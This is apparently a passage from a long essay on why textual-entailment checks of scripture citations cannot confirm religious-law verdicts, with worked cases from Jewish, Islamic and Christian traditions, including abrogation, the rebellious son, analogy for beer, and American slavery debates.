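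Four statements are easy to confuse here, and each step from one to the next needs a premise of its own.

| Statement | Premise that the step needs |
|---|---|
| The text commands X. | *Reading*: these words order X, and not something else. |
| God commands X. | *Provenance*: the passage records an order that God gave, directly or through someone who spoke for God. |
| X is obligatory for those addressed. | *Authority*: God's commands bind the people to whom God gives them. |
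| You ought to do X now. | *Application*: you are one of those people, the command is still in force and covers your case, and no other duty outweighs it. |

Job's wife's command fails at the first line of the table because the provenance premise is false for it. The two verdicts about the lost eye diverge earlier, over how to read the text. A literalist and a rabbi could agree on everything else in the table and still give the attacker different penalties. Other disputes are only about application, as when two people agree about what God commanded ancient Israel but disagree about whether the command applies to either of them.

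"Command" is a slightly awkward word for much of this material. Exodus 21 is mostly rules about what happens when men fight or oxen gore, and it contains few direct orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) notes that philosophers of law have mostly followed H. L. A. Hart in treating laws as rules rather than commands, and it describes a recent proposal that God is better understood as a maker of rules. Adopting that proposal would change the wording of the four statements, but the premises would still be needed, since we can also ask who made a rule, whether it binds and whom it covers.

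A language model's answer typically contains one short sentence, such as "He must pay for the cure", with the verse attached. That sentence could express the first, third or fourth statement, and its grammar does not show which. The "according to the passage" test treats it as the first.

### Commands are neither true nor false

Logicians have their own reason to be careful with the first statement. Someone can obey or ignore the order "Pay for his cure!", but the order is neither true nor false. Textual entailment depends on whether a reader would infer that a sentence is most likely *true*, so the inferred sentence cannot be an order.

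Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* describes a puzzle known as Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen. On the usual definition, only sentences that can be true or false can be premises or conclusions of an inference, which excludes commands. Yet people do seem to infer orders from orders. If the Sheriff of Nottingham orders his men to hang everyone who lives in the forest, and Robin's band lives there, the men will conclude that they are to hang Robin's band.

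Anyone checking a command for entailment therefore has to restate it as a declarative sentence, and there are two different ways to do this. "The passage orders him to pay for the cure" reports the command. It is true if the words are there and have that meaning, even if God does not exist. "He ought to pay for the cure" endorses the command, and is true only if he has that duty. An ordinary "must" can mean either.

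Logicians also want to know which further commands follow from a given one. One standard answer, which Jørgensen accepted, comes from Walter Dubislav. The logician describes the state of affairs in which people carry out the command, draws ordinary conclusions from that description, and turns the result back into a command. In Dubislav's biblical example, "Thou shalt not kill" becomes "no human being kills another". Cain and Abel are human beings, so Cain does not kill Abel, and this becomes a command to Cain not to kill Abel. Later logicians reached much the same result by replacing truth with satisfaction, so that one command follows from others if nobody could satisfy the others without satisfying it.

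The method works well for simple cases, but it can derive too much when factual premises are added. Hansen describes a man who must support his aged parents and can do so only by robbing somebody. If commands and facts together yield further commands, he now has an order to rob. Jurists in a legal tradition would block this inference by citing the prohibition on theft, but that presupposes a view about which duties limit which others. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, warns that satisfaction is only a starting point, because conditional commands such as "If you love me, kiss me" combine a description with an order. Most of the injury laws have this conditional form.

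Dubislav's method also has to start from a description of what counts as obedience. If obeying "eye for eye" means that whoever blinds another loses an eye, then Reuben, who blinded Simeon, shall lose an eye. If it means that the attacker pays, then Reuben shall pay. Both inferences are equally valid, so their validity doesn't help us choose between the two readings.

Hansen concludes that no logic of commands exists. People can instead reason about what is obligatory *according to* given commands, using ordinary sentences that are true or false. An example he takes from the legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik shows that even these reports need care. Jesus said "Love your neighbour", but he did not say "Love Mr X", even if Mr X lives next door. A model may fairly write that the second command follows from the first, but if it writes that Jesus told people to love Mr X, it has invented a quotation.

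### Does a command create a duty?

In *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, the seventeenth-century Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth argued against the theory that every obligation exists because someone, such as God or a sovereign, has commanded it. Many believers regard "God commands it, so you must do it" as complete, but Cudworth argued that it cannot fully explain duty.

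Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, reconstructs Cudworth's argument. If a stranger orders you to bring him his slippers, you do not acquire a duty to do it. So if God's orders do create duties, they must have an authority that the stranger's order lacks. Cudworth takes this authority to include a prior duty to obey God. On the theory he is attacking, that duty must also come from a command, presumably a command to obey God's commands. But this command would create no duty for people who did not already have a duty to obey God, and those who did would not need it. At least one duty must therefore come from somewhere else, which is why Cudworth calls the obligation to obey such laws "older than all laws".

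Schroeder identifies a flaw in this simple version, which is that "You ought to do what God commands" has two readings. The categorical reading is that you already have a duty, which is to obey God. The conditional reading is only that *if* God commands you to do something, you ought to do it. The conditional could be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any duties. It is enough to distinguish God from the stranger without itself being a duty that the theory would have to trace to a command. Schroeder then develops a stronger version of Cudworth's argument. He also notes that the simple version, if it worked, would count equally against theories that derive all duties from self-interest, from a hypothetical contract or from whatever produces the most good.

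Some defenders of divine command theory accept one basic obligation to obey God and derive only the others from commands. This concedes Cudworth's point, but believers lose little by it. Robert Adams argues that no prior duty is necessary, because being wrong *is* being contrary to the commands of a loving God, in the way that water is H₂O. If a command and the obligation are the same thing, no second obligation is needed to connect them. Choo (2019), in *The Prior Obligations Objection to Theological Stateism*, presents Cudworth's challenge as a dilemma. Without an obligation to obey God, it is hard to see how commands could oblige anyone, but if there is such an obligation, something other than a command must ground it. Choo recommends a "metaethical" form of divine command theory to escape the dilemma.

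Adams's identity is a substantial claim that, by his own account, is plausible only if God is benevolent and just. A person who doubts that such a God exists therefore has no reason to accept it. The identity also would not close Hume's gap by logic alone. Pigden argues similarly that even if natural facts necessitate moral ones, the connection is not a truth of logic, and one cannot derive the duty from the facts without stating that connection as a premise.

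Cudworth and Adams disagree about what explains the authority premise, but someone assessing a citation does not have to settle their dispute. A believer can use the premise without knowing which of them is right.

### What believers share and outsiders do not

An observant Jew who asks about halakha already accepts the Torah's provenance and authority, and the sages in Bava Kamma never argue about whether one should obey God. These premises are the same for every verse, so accepting them once is enough for thousands of citations. The reading and the application change from verse to verse, so they have to be worked out for each citation.

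A developer could instruct a check to assume that God's commands in the Torah bind Jews. For users who share that assumption, this would answer both Hume's and Cudworth's objections. It would not help with the case of the lost eye, because a model that read Exodus 21:24 literally would still approve the wrong verdict. It might even do so with more confidence, since the matching words would now also count as an authoritative command.

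The premise is easy to grant only in its general form, that God's commands bind those who receive them. Many Christians accept this and believe that Exodus is the word of God, but do not think that its penalties for injury apply to them.

A reader outside the tradition accepts neither provenance nor authority. Even with every interpretive premise supplied, the citation can show this reader at most that the attacker must pay under halakha. In Russell's terms, that claim is descriptive. No S-shift changes it, because what halakha requires stays the same whichever worlds are superb. An atheist can accurately describe the five payments without endorsing them, just as a historian can explain what Roman law required of a debtor without thinking that anyone should treat debtors that way.

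Adams once held that insiders and outsiders mean different things by the same words. In 1973 he proposed that "obligatory", as Jews and Christians use it, means "commanded by a loving God". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a believer who calls an act obligatory and an atheist who denies it would then not be disagreeing. Adams later dropped the proposal and accepted that both sides share one concept. On that view, a language model that tells the general public "you must pay for his cure" is making a claim about their duties, not just using religious vocabulary. Some of them have reason to reject that claim, even if the model has reported the law perfectly.

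A more careful model would write "Jewish law requires you to pay for his cure". For a reader who does not keep halakha, the tradition's sources can support only this version. An entailment check given only Exodus 21:19 may well score the version without "Jewish law" higher, because the verse requires the attacker to pay but does not mention Jewish law.

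## Passages whose stated rule is not the ruling

Someone who accepts a scripture's authority still has to work out which of its rules apply today, and to whom. A later rule may have cancelled an earlier one, or a law may have conditions that almost nobody meets. Some instructions were meant for one person, and some speeches belong to characters the book condemns. An entailment check can correctly identify what such a passage says and still approve a verdict that the tradition rejects.

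The check results in this table are again predictions from the wording, not measurements.

| Passage | Verdict a check would probably pass | What the tradition holds | Premise that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quran 2:240 | "A husband must leave his widow a year's maintenance and housing." | Most scholars: she inherits a fixed share instead. | Later verses ended the force of this one. |
| Deuteronomy 21:18–21 | "A court should have a stubborn, disobedient son stoned." | Only a boy who meets a long list of conditions is liable. | The details of the law limit whom it covers. |
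| The hadith of Salim | "A woman can make a grown man her relative by nursing him." | Most jurists: only nursing in infancy creates kinship. | The Prophet made an exception for one household. |
| The Prophet's first answer about kissing during a fast | "You may kiss your wife while fasting." | Some people may, and others should not. | The answer depends on who is asking. |
| Job 22:5–23 | "A man who has lost everything should repent of the sins that caused it." | God rebukes the speaker. | The book does not endorse everything its characters say. |

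### A year's provision for widows

Abrogation is the doctrine that a later revealed rule can cancel an earlier one whose words remain in the text. The standard example is Quran 2:240, under which dying husbands should leave their wives "a year's maintenance (and residence) without turning them out". *Surah 2. Al-Baqara*, a page on the Islamic reference site Alim, prints this translation with commentary by the fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Kathir. He reports that most scholars consider the verse abrogated by 2:234, which requires a widow to wait four months and ten days before remarrying.

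Scholars see a conflict between the two verses because of reports about how the first Muslims lived. The texts alone don't obviously conflict, since one concerns a widow's keep and the other concerns remarriage, and a family could follow both. According to Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet, a widow used to spend a year in her husband's house as her waiting period, supported by his estate. Two later verses then replaced this arrangement. Verse 2:234 shortened the wait, and 4:12 replaced her support with a quarter of the estate if her husband left no child and an eighth if he did. So a widow with children whose husband left 80,000 dinars inherits 10,000, regardless of what a year's keep would have cost.

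The order of the verses makes this harder to see, because 2:234 comes before the verse it abrogated. Ibn al-Zubayr, a younger companion of the Prophet, asked the caliph Uthman why he had kept 2:240 when he collected the Quran. Uthman answered that he would not move any part of the text from its place. Ibn Kathir explains that the question arose from a worry that a verse placed after its replacement might look as if it were still valid. A lawyer who applied the traditional rule for wills, that a later clause overrides an earlier one, would reach the wrong result. IslamWeb's *Abrogation of verse [2:240] by verse [2:234]* (2017), a fatwa for a reader puzzled by the same thing, quotes the medieval scholar al-Suyuti, who says such verses stay because believers earn a reward for reciting them and because they remind believers of a hardship that God has lifted.

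A minority reconciled the verses. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 4531*, a report in the most respected Sunni hadith collection, the early commentator Mujahid holds that 2:240 came after 2:234 and added to it. On his reading, the widow must wait four months and ten days, and the other seven months and twenty nights of the year are a bequest that she may use or decline, which is why 2:240 says there is no blame if she leaves. But Ibn Kathir lists Mujahid among those who thought that 2:234 had abrogated 2:240, so reports of his opinion conflict. Another early authority, Ata, says in the same hadith that the inheritance rules later cancelled the right to housing.

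The verdict about a year's maintenance is a false pass on the majority view, but roughly right on Mujahid's as long as the widow is free to leave. The two sides disagree about which verse came first, and the wording doesn't settle that. Giving the check both verses would probably not help, because someone who reads them together without knowing their history will tend to reconcile them, much as Mujahid did.

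Scholars who agree that the one-year rule has lapsed still disagree about a widow's housing during the shorter wait. Ibn Kathir cites the case of Fari'a, whose husband had been killed by his runaway servants and had left her no house of his own. The Prophet first allowed her to return to her family, then called her back and told her to stay at home until her term ended. Some scholars take this as proof that a widow must remain in her husband's house for the four months and ten days.

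In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Misunderstanding of Sharia Rulings*, Abdullah (2026) warns that language models may apply an abrogated ruling because they cannot connect texts historically. The study put legal questions to Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini, but none of its printed examples involves an abrogated verse, so the warning is plausible but untested.

### The rebellious son

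Under Deuteronomy 21:18–21, if a "stubborn and rebellious son" still disobeys his parents after they punish him, they must bring him to the elders at the gate, where the men of the city stone him. The Wexner Foundation's source sheet *Sanhedrin 68b-71a* (2022) prints the passage for students of the Talmud. The rabbis restricted this law until it covered almost nobody, though they never declared that it had lapsed.

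According to the Mishnah, printed with the Talmud's discussion in Sefaria's *Sanhedrin 71a*, the boy is liable only if he eats meat and drinks wine, has stolen from his father, and eats on someone else's property. The Talmud explains that a boy can easily steal from his father and isn't afraid of being caught when he eats away from home, so he is likely to go on to worse things. If he eats at home, fear will restrain him, and he will rarely get the chance to steal from strangers. Suppose a boy of thirteen takes money from his father's purse, buys meat and wine, and has them in his father's house. He is exempt under the Mishnah, although a reader of Deuteronomy alone might well think him liable.

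Both parents must want the stubborn and rebellious son punished. The court first warns the boy before three people and has him flogged, and only if he does it again do twenty-three judges try him, with the first three present. He can be liable only during a short period around puberty, and he must have eaten at least a *tartemar* of meat and drunk half a *log* of wine, both small ancient measures. Sefaria's *The stubborn and rebellious son* includes the Talmud's explanation that such a boy will eventually run through his father's money and rob people on the roads, so it is better that he die before he becomes guilty of that. On this view, he is punished for robberies he is expected to commit, which is hard to guess from a passage about disobedience.

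Many of the restrictions come from the cited words. The parents must "lay hold of him", so both must have hands. They "bring him out", which excludes a lame parent, and they "say" something to the elders, which excludes a mute one. Because they call him "this son of ours", neither can be blind, and because he ignores their voices, neither can be deaf. An ordinary reader would take these phrases as description, but the interpretation assumes that each sets a legal condition. Not every condition has such a basis, and the Talmud acknowledges that for the meat and wine there is no proof, only an allusion in Proverbs.

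Rabbi Yehuda went further than his colleagues and concluded from "our voices" that the parents must sound alike, and therefore also look alike and be the same height. The Talmud connects his opinion with a teaching that there has never been a stubborn and rebellious son and never will be, and that the Torah includes the law so that people can study it and earn a reward. It also suggests that the teaching may come from Rabbi Shimon, who asks whether a father and mother would really have their son stoned over some meat and Italian wine. Rabbi Yonatan replies that he once saw such a son and sat on his grave.

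My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 71* notes that Rabbi Yehuda's rule was a minority opinion and that the majority required only that the parents be of one mind. A model that wrote "this law can never apply" would be repeating a famous view rather than the agreed law. But all the sages on the page agree that disobedience alone is not enough. A model that tells the parents of a disobedient teenager that halakha prescribes stoning has made a serious mistake, even though its citation would pass an entailment check.

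Abdullah reports a case in which a model seems to have dropped the conditions of a ruling. He asked one of the three programs whether a Muslim may miss Friday prayer because he is busy earning his living and guarding his property. It answered yes and quoted a broad permission attributed to al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist. Abdullah objects that the program left out the restrictions attached to that sentence. But the al-Nawawi excerpt he prints for comparison is about when excused people may say the noon prayer, and it doesn't contain the program's sentence. The program may have invented the quotation. A check that received the quotation as its source would pass the answer whether the quotation was cut short or invented.

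### Salim's nursing

In a hadith in *Sahih Muslim*, the Prophet tells Sahla bint Suhayl to nurse Salim, a grown man who had been brought up as a son in her household and still came and went freely in her home. In Islamic law, a woman who nurses a child becomes its relative, so the two can never marry and the rules that keep unrelated men and women apart no longer apply to them.

Most jurists consider this a special permission for Salim, as did most of the Prophet's wives, though a reader could easily conclude that any woman may do the same with any man. They rely partly on another hadith, in which the Prophet says that only nursing that satisfies hunger counts, which they take to mean nursing a baby. But the Prophet's wife Aisha and the jurist Ibn Hazm held that the permission was general, and Ibn Taymiyya allowed it in cases of need.

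Modern practice in Egypt follows the majority. Egypt's former Grand Mufti, Ali Gomaa, explains in Sada El-Balad's *How Did the Verse on Forbidden Marriages Organise Kinship in Islam?* (2026) that nursing creates kinship only during a child's first two years and after five separate feedings, whether from the breast or a cup. The country's official fatwa bodies do not apply the rule that adult nursing creates kinship in their advice or in the courts. Gomaa adds that agreement among the founders of the four Sunni schools is not necessarily a binding consensus.

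A stricter check that refused the general verdict because the hadith only reports what the Prophet told one woman would get Salim's case right, but the same reason would exclude much sound law. Hadiths very often report what the Prophet said to one person on one occasion, and jurists routinely draw general rules from them. A jurist needs the other hadith and the opinions of the Prophet's household to know that this instruction is an exception. *A Model-Theoretic Formalization of Al-Khwārizmī's 'ilm al-farā'iḍ* (Abdelwahab, 2026) lists both kinds of evidence among the things Islamic law includes besides the literal meaning of words.

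At least one language model has made this mistake. *How Accurately Can AI Give "Fatwas"?* (2026), an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, reports that a model asked about adult nursing answered "yes, permissible" and added conditions that have no basis in fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence. The example comes from a master's thesis by Omar Amer at the Franco-Arab University of Africa in Mali. Amer asked models such as ChatGPT and Bard thirty questions on subjects from prayer and divorce to cryptocurrency, and compared the answers with reliable sources and jurists' opinions.

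The example is real but limited evidence that fluent models can miss a special permission. Google renamed Bard "Gemini" in early 2024, so some of the answers may come from models that are now very old. The newspaper doesn't report which model answered yes, or whether that answer cited the hadith of Salim. If it did, an entailment check would probably have passed the answer.

### The old man and the young man

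A man asked the Prophet whether he could kiss his wife while fasting, and the Prophet said yes. Another man asked the same thing, and the Prophet said no. The first man was old and the second was young. The usual explanation is that a young man is more likely to get carried away and break his fast. Prothom Alo, which retells the hadith in two articles, uses it to explain why a correct statement of the law is not yet a fatwa. A mufti, the scholar who issues a fatwa, also has to decide how the general rule applies to the person asking.

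If a retrieval system finds only the first half of the hadith, an entailment check will pass "You may kiss your wife while fasting". With the whole hadith, a good check should reject that sentence and accept "An old man may kiss his wife while fasting". That is an improvement, but a user who hasn't given his age still can't tell whether he may, because the missing premise is a fact about him that scripture doesn't contain.

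In Amer's tests, a model told a diabetic that fasting was permissible if their health allowed it. Prothom Alo calls this incomplete rather than wrong, because a mufti would ask about the patient's condition and the doctor's advice, and might forbid the fast altogether. The article opens with a hadith that shows why such questions matter. A traveller with a head wound needed to wash for ritual purity and asked his companions whether he could use clean earth instead. They told him he could not, since he had water, so he washed and died of it. The Prophet said that they had killed him, and asked why they hadn't inquired when they did not know.

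### The fool and Job's friends

Psalm 14:1 includes the sentence "The fool says in his heart, 'There is no God.'" Any competent entailment check given the whole verse will attribute the statement to the fool. It will make a mistake only if the retrieval system returns "There is no God" without the rest of the sentence, and developers can fix that by retrieving whole verses.

Job's friends are a harder case. After Job loses his children, his wealth and his health, his friend Eliphaz tells him that his wickedness must be great and advises him to return to God. Read alone, the speech is eloquent and pious. A model could cite it to tell a bereaved father that he should repent of whatever sin caused his loss, and the passage would entail the advice. Twenty chapters later, in Job 42:7, God says he is angry with Eliphaz and his two friends because they have not spoken rightly about God. A system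 that divides its sources into hundred-word passages, as the ALCE benchmark does, will put the speech and that verse in different passages.

Christians cannot accept the simplest remedy, a blanket ban on citing Job's friends, because in 1 Corinthians 3:19 Paul approvingly quotes Eliphaz's line about God catching the wise in their craftiness. A Christian reader must therefore judge which of Eliphaz's statements God's rebuke covers. It clearly covers the claim that Job suffered for his wickedness, since the opening chapters call Job blameless.

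### Slavery and the plain sense of the Bible

Most of these errors are easy to correct if you know the tradition. The American debate about slavery was different because both sides knew the Bible very well. Mark Noll, a historian of American Christianity, examines it in *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* (2006). According to the book's WorldCat summary, believers agreed that the Bible was authoritative and that people should read it by common sense, but they disagreed sharply about what it taught on slavery. *Both Read the Same Bible* (2008), a review in Christianity Today by the historian Robert Tracy McKenzie, takes its title from Lincoln's remark about North and South.

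Defenders of slavery could cite direct texts. Leviticus 25:44–46 allows the Israelites to buy slaves from the surrounding nations and from foreigners living among them, to own them as property and to leave them to their children. The King James translation reads, "they shall be your bondmen for ever". In the New Testament, Paul sends Onesimus, an escaped slave, back to his master Philemon with a letter. Knowt's *Exhaustive Study Notes on Noll's Theological Crisis and Raboteau's Invisible Institution*, a student's summary, lists both texts together with Noah's curse on Canaan in Genesis 9.

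An entailment check would pass "The Bible allowed people to own slaves" based on Leviticus, which is correct as a statement about ancient Israel. It would very probably also pass "The Bible permits slavery", which an American in 1860 would have understood as a verdict about his own country. The letter to Philemon is less clear, since Paul sends back one man and asks Philemon to receive him "no longer as a slave" but as a dear brother. Scholars still debate whether Paul was asking for the man's freedom.

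The defenders had serious reasons for reading this way. The Christian Century explains in its review of Noll that American Protestants believed a faith open to everybody needed a book that everybody could understand. If Paul tells slaves to obey their masters, a farmer who knows no Greek can see what he means. On this view, a theologian who finds the opposite meaning in the text is taking the Bible away from ordinary believers. Defenders also pointed out that the apostles lived among slaveholders, gave them instructions and never ordered them to free their slaves. They argued that anyone who rejected such texts because slavery felt wrong was putting his own conscience above God's word. Some abolitionists seemed to prove their point. William Lloyd Garrison, the best known, came to argue openly that nobody has to believe something merely because it is in the Bible.

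This reasoning also persuaded people outside the slave states. *What Divides Us*, the Christian Reformed Church's introduction to Noll's book for church members, notes that people in both North and South thought a plain reading of the Bible clearly supported slavery.

Opponents of slavery who wanted to keep the Bible's authority needed further premises, and they had two main arguments. One appealed to the direction of the Bible as a whole. God frees the Israelites from slavery in Egypt, Paul teaches in Acts that God made all nations from one blood, and Jesus tells his followers to treat others as they would like to be treated. If these principles outrank the permission in Leviticus, then the permission was a concession to its time. The Bible has a precedent for this in Matthew 19:8, where Jesus explains that Moses allowed divorce only because people's hearts were hard, and that it was not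 so from the beginning.

The defenders answered that a general principle does not cancel a specific rule. A judge would not want to go to prison himself, but the golden rule doesn't oblige him to release every convict. In the same way, they argued, it requires a master to treat his slave as he would reasonably wish to be treated if he were a slave. This reply is stronger than it looks, because the golden rule alone does not show which social positions are legitimate. The opponents still had to argue that slavery was unjust in itself. The divorce precedent also gave the opponents less support than they needed, because Jesus himself withdraws the permission for divorce, and no verse withdraws the permission for slavery.

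In their other argument, they accepted that God had permitted slavery in ancient Israel but denied that American slavery was the same. Exodus 21:16 prescribes death for kidnapping a man and selling him, and many captives in the Atlantic trade had been kidnapped. Deuteronomy 23:15–16 forbids returning an escaped slave to his master, which the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required. A few lines after "eye for eye", Exodus requires a master who destroys a slave's eye or knocks out his tooth to free the slave, a rule Southern law did not have. Defenders could reply that these were abuses to reform, and some Southern ministers did ask for laws protecting slaves' marriages and letting slaves learn to read the Bible. But defenders who reply this way concede that Leviticus did not justify slavery as Americans practised it.

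Race was the largest difference between biblical and American slavery. The slaves in Leviticus come from the nations around Israel, and the passage does not mention colour. Noah's curse falls on Canaan, and Genesis places his descendants in the land of Canaan, not in the parts of Africa from which slave ships sailed. To justify the enslavement of black Americans from these texts, a defender had to add the premise that the texts applied to black people in particular and not, for example, to Irish immigrants. According to McKenzie, Noll argues that white people in both regions took for granted that biblical slavery "could only mean black slavery". Christian defenders also had to explain why the permission in Leviticus still held when they ignored so much else in the book, including the jubilee in the same chapter, when Israelites recover land they have sold.

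So the defenders' plain reading also relied on interpretive premises, which were harder to notice because most white readers shared them. The opponents had to state their premises openly in a culture that distrusted complicated interpretation, and McKenzie reports Noll's view that this "doomed" the more careful biblical argument. That argument would also have required the country to reject racial prejudice, which it did not do until late in the twentieth century, if it has done so even now.

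This is awkward for a test based on what a typical reader would infer. The definition of textual entailment allows common background knowledge, and what white Americans considered common knowledge in 1860 included a prejudice. Many annotators hired from among them would probably have labelled Leviticus as support for Southern slavery, and a check trained on their labels would have reproduced that judgment. Enslaved Christians would probably have labelled it differently. Patheos' *Slavery and 'the question of how to interpret the Bible'* points out that the heated debate Noll describes took place only among white Christians, as he briefly acknowledges. The Christian Century similarly argues that common sense can guide a group only as long as its members reach the same conclusions.

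Almost every church now condemns slavery, so the verdict that the Bible permits it today would be a false pass for nearly any Christian user. The question was settled in America because the North won, as the Christian Reformed Church's introduction explains, and not because Protestants agreed on a better reading. In a passage reprinted by the blog Under Much Grace (2008), Noll quotes the theologian Philip Schaff: "the negro question lies far deeper than the slavery question". Schaff saw that these were two questions but, like most of his contemporaries, kept treating them as one. Noll argues that systematic racism continued unchecked after abolition because they had never separated what the Bible taught about race from what it taught about slavery.

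## Rulings that reach beyond the words of the passage

Religious traditions also apply scripture to things it never mentions, such as beer, chicken with cheese or a church organ. Scholars may regard such a ruling as firmly based on a passage, although a typical reader would never draw it from that passage. An entailment check will tend to give these rulings a false fail, as may have happened with some of the specialists' claims in ExpertQA. The check results below are again predictions based on the wording.

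### From wine to beer

Quran 5:90 calls *khamr*, gambling, idols and divining arrows filth and the work of Satan, and tells believers to avoid them. In its narrow sense, *khamr* means grape wine. Suppose a model cites this verse to support the sentence "A Muslim may not drink beer". A. J. Arberry translates *khamr* as "wine", and a check against his version would probably fail the sentence, because an ordinary reader couldn't conclude from a ban on wine that beer is banned too. Abdullah Yusuf Ali translates it as "intoxicants", and a check against his version would probably pass the sentence. The law is the same in both cases, but Ali's translation already extends the rule to beer.

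Jurists make this extension by *qiyas*, or analogy. Habib, in *A critical arguments of zahiris arguments against the methodology of Qiyas*, lists its four parts and illustrates them with wine. With beer as the new case, they are:

- the original case (*asl*), which is grape wine;
- its ruling (*hukm*), that wine is forbidden;
- the effective cause (*'illa*), the feature that explains the ruling, which is that wine intoxicates;
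- the new case (*far'*), which is beer.

The verse forbids wine but doesn't mention beer. A jurist extends the ruling to beer because beer also intoxicates. A lenient check could accept that fact as common knowledge. The harder premise is that God forbade wine *because* it intoxicates. The next verse hints at this by saying that Satan uses wine and gambling to stir up hatred and keep people from prayer. But gambling doesn't intoxicate anyone, so the jurist still has to argue that intoxication is the reason for the ban on wine.

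Not every cause lets jurists extend a ruling to new cases. The Quran lets a traveller postpone the Ramadan fast, and the obvious purpose is to spare people hardship. But jurists treat the journey itself as the cause, because a journey is easier to identify than hardship. A passenger in a comfortable train may therefore postpone his fast. A foundry worker cannot claim the traveller's concession by analogy, however hard his day is, though he may have another excuse, such as danger to his health. An entailment check would be right to reject the verse about travellers as support for "A foundry worker may postpone his fast".

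### Finding the cause by elimination

One classical way to find the cause, called *al-sabr wa al-taqsim* (roughly "testing and dividing"), is to list the features of the original case and eliminate those that cannot explain the ruling. *Al-Sabru wa al-Taqsim*, a guide from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia, describes a jurist who first discards the unrelated features and then tests the rest. Its first example is the ban on intoxicants.

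Wine is a liquid, comes from grapes, is often red, and intoxicates. Of these properties, only intoxication can explain why it is forbidden. Water is also a liquid and grape juice also comes from grapes, yet both are lawful. Colour has no effect on the law of food and drink, and white wine is just as forbidden as red.

It also leaves a candidate that is easy to miss, which is the combination of intoxicating *and* coming from grapes. None of the lawful drinks above has both features, so none of them eliminates it. The difference between the two candidates is clearer in a table of what a jurist knows before the analogy:

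| | From grapes | Not from grapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Intoxicates** | Forbidden (wine) | ? (beer) |
| **Does not intoxicate** | Allowed (grape juice) | Allowed (water) |

The cause of the ban on wine is intoxication if beer is also forbidden, and intoxication by a grape drink if beer is allowed. A jurist who wants to use the cause to decide about beer therefore needs some other reason to prefer one candidate. The usual reason is suitability, meaning that drunkenness explains why a lawgiver would forbid a drink better than its being made from grapes, which doesn't explain it at all.

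Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Şabr wa al-Taqsim*, turned the elimination into an algorithm. The worked example is dry ablution in the Shafi'i school, where a person purifies himself for prayer with clean earth instead of water. Whether he may do this depends on five yes-or-no questions: is he ritually impure, has the time for the prayer begun, does he have suitable earth, does he have water, and does he have a valid excuse for not using it? The school allows dry ablution in three of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers.

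The algorithm tries every partial set of answers, 3⁵ = 243 in all, since each question can have the answer yes, the answer no, or none. It keeps a set if every row of the table that matches it has the same ruling, then deletes any set that contains a shorter one with the same result. Two rules for allowing dry ablution survive. In both, the person is impure, the time has begun and the earth is suitable. One adds that he has no water, and the other that he has an excuse. The shared parts are the conditions of the ruling, and the parts that differ are the candidate causes:

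$$\text{allowed} = (\text{impure} \wedge \text{time} \wedge \text{earth}) \wedge (\neg\text{water} \vee \text{excuse})$$

The traveller had water, but his head wound gave him an excuse. His companions reasoned as if only a lack of water could excuse him.

Abdelwahab proves that the algorithm finds exactly the shortest rules if the chapter of law is "closed". A chapter is closed when a fixed list of concepts can describe every future case and the table already contains a ruling for every combination of them. If a case needs a new concept, jurists must reopen the chapter and rebuild the table. The algorithm also cannot assess suitability, which Abdelwahab leaves to jurists.

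These assumptions are reasonable for dry ablution, which a school's handbook covers thoroughly, but they remove the problem that analogy is supposed to solve. For the table of drinks, the algorithm could not start without a ruling on beer, and it would return whichever cause matched the ruling someone had entered. The algorithm would also find only one rule for forbidding a drink, whatever the ruling on beer was. Abdelwahab acknowledges that with a single rule the table cannot separate the cause from the conditions, so a jurist has to do it.

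### "Every intoxicant is khamr"

Some early jurists did not extend the full ban on khamr to every intoxicating drink. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, and his student Abu Yusuf restricted khamr to raw, fermented grape juice, which was forbidden even in a drop. They held that a drink brewed from honey or barley was lawful as long as the drinker stopped before he got drunk. They could point to a saying attributed to Ibn Abbas, that God forbade wine in itself, and drunkenness from every other drink. Another of Abu Hanifa's students, al-Shaybani, forbade these other drinks in any amount, and later Hanafis generally followed him.

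Cooked grape juice, or *tila'*, was another disputed drink. The caliph Umar II (d. 720) prohibited the intoxicating kind. *ʿUmar ii and the Prohibition of Ṭilāʾ* traces the prohibition to a lost edict and suggests that an earthquake in Syria prompted it, because the caliph feared that people who drank intoxicants would bring a similar disaster on all Muslims. The article also concludes that the edicts against date wine in his name are forgeries. The definition of khamr matters in practice again because many modern products contain ethanol, much of it not from grapes. Al Balagh Academy's *Revising The Fiqh of Khamr and Alcohol* (2024) guides Muslims on such products.

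A hadith in Sahih Muslim makes the analogy almost unnecessary: "Every intoxicant is khamr, and every intoxicant is forbidden." If a model cites this hadith instead of Quran 5:90, the sentence about beer will very probably pass the check, since the only missing premise is that beer intoxicates. The same correct verdict can therefore fail with one citation and pass with another. When a sentence fails, a developer should look for a closer source before deleting it.

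Hanafis who defended the older view took "intoxicant" in the hadith to mean the cup that actually makes someone drunk, which would leave the first small glass lawful. Their opponents cited another hadith, which forbids even a small amount of anything that intoxicates in large amounts. A check given only the first hadith would probably still pass "Even a sip of beer is forbidden", because few readers would think of the Hanafi interpretation.

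Traditions that reject this kind of analogy can also forbid beer. WikiShia's *Qiyas*, an article in a Shi'i encyclopedia, explains that Shi'i scholars consider an analogy invalid if jurists have inferred the cause of the original ruling, while Sunni scholars accept it. Shi'i jurists have hadiths from their Imams that forbid beer by name. The Zahiris, a Sunni school that rejected analogy altogether, relied on hadiths such as "every intoxicant is khamr". A Sunni jurist who accepts analogy may therefore consider the verse about wine good support for forbidding beer, while a Zahiri who also forbids it would want a different citation.

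### Saying "uff" to your parents

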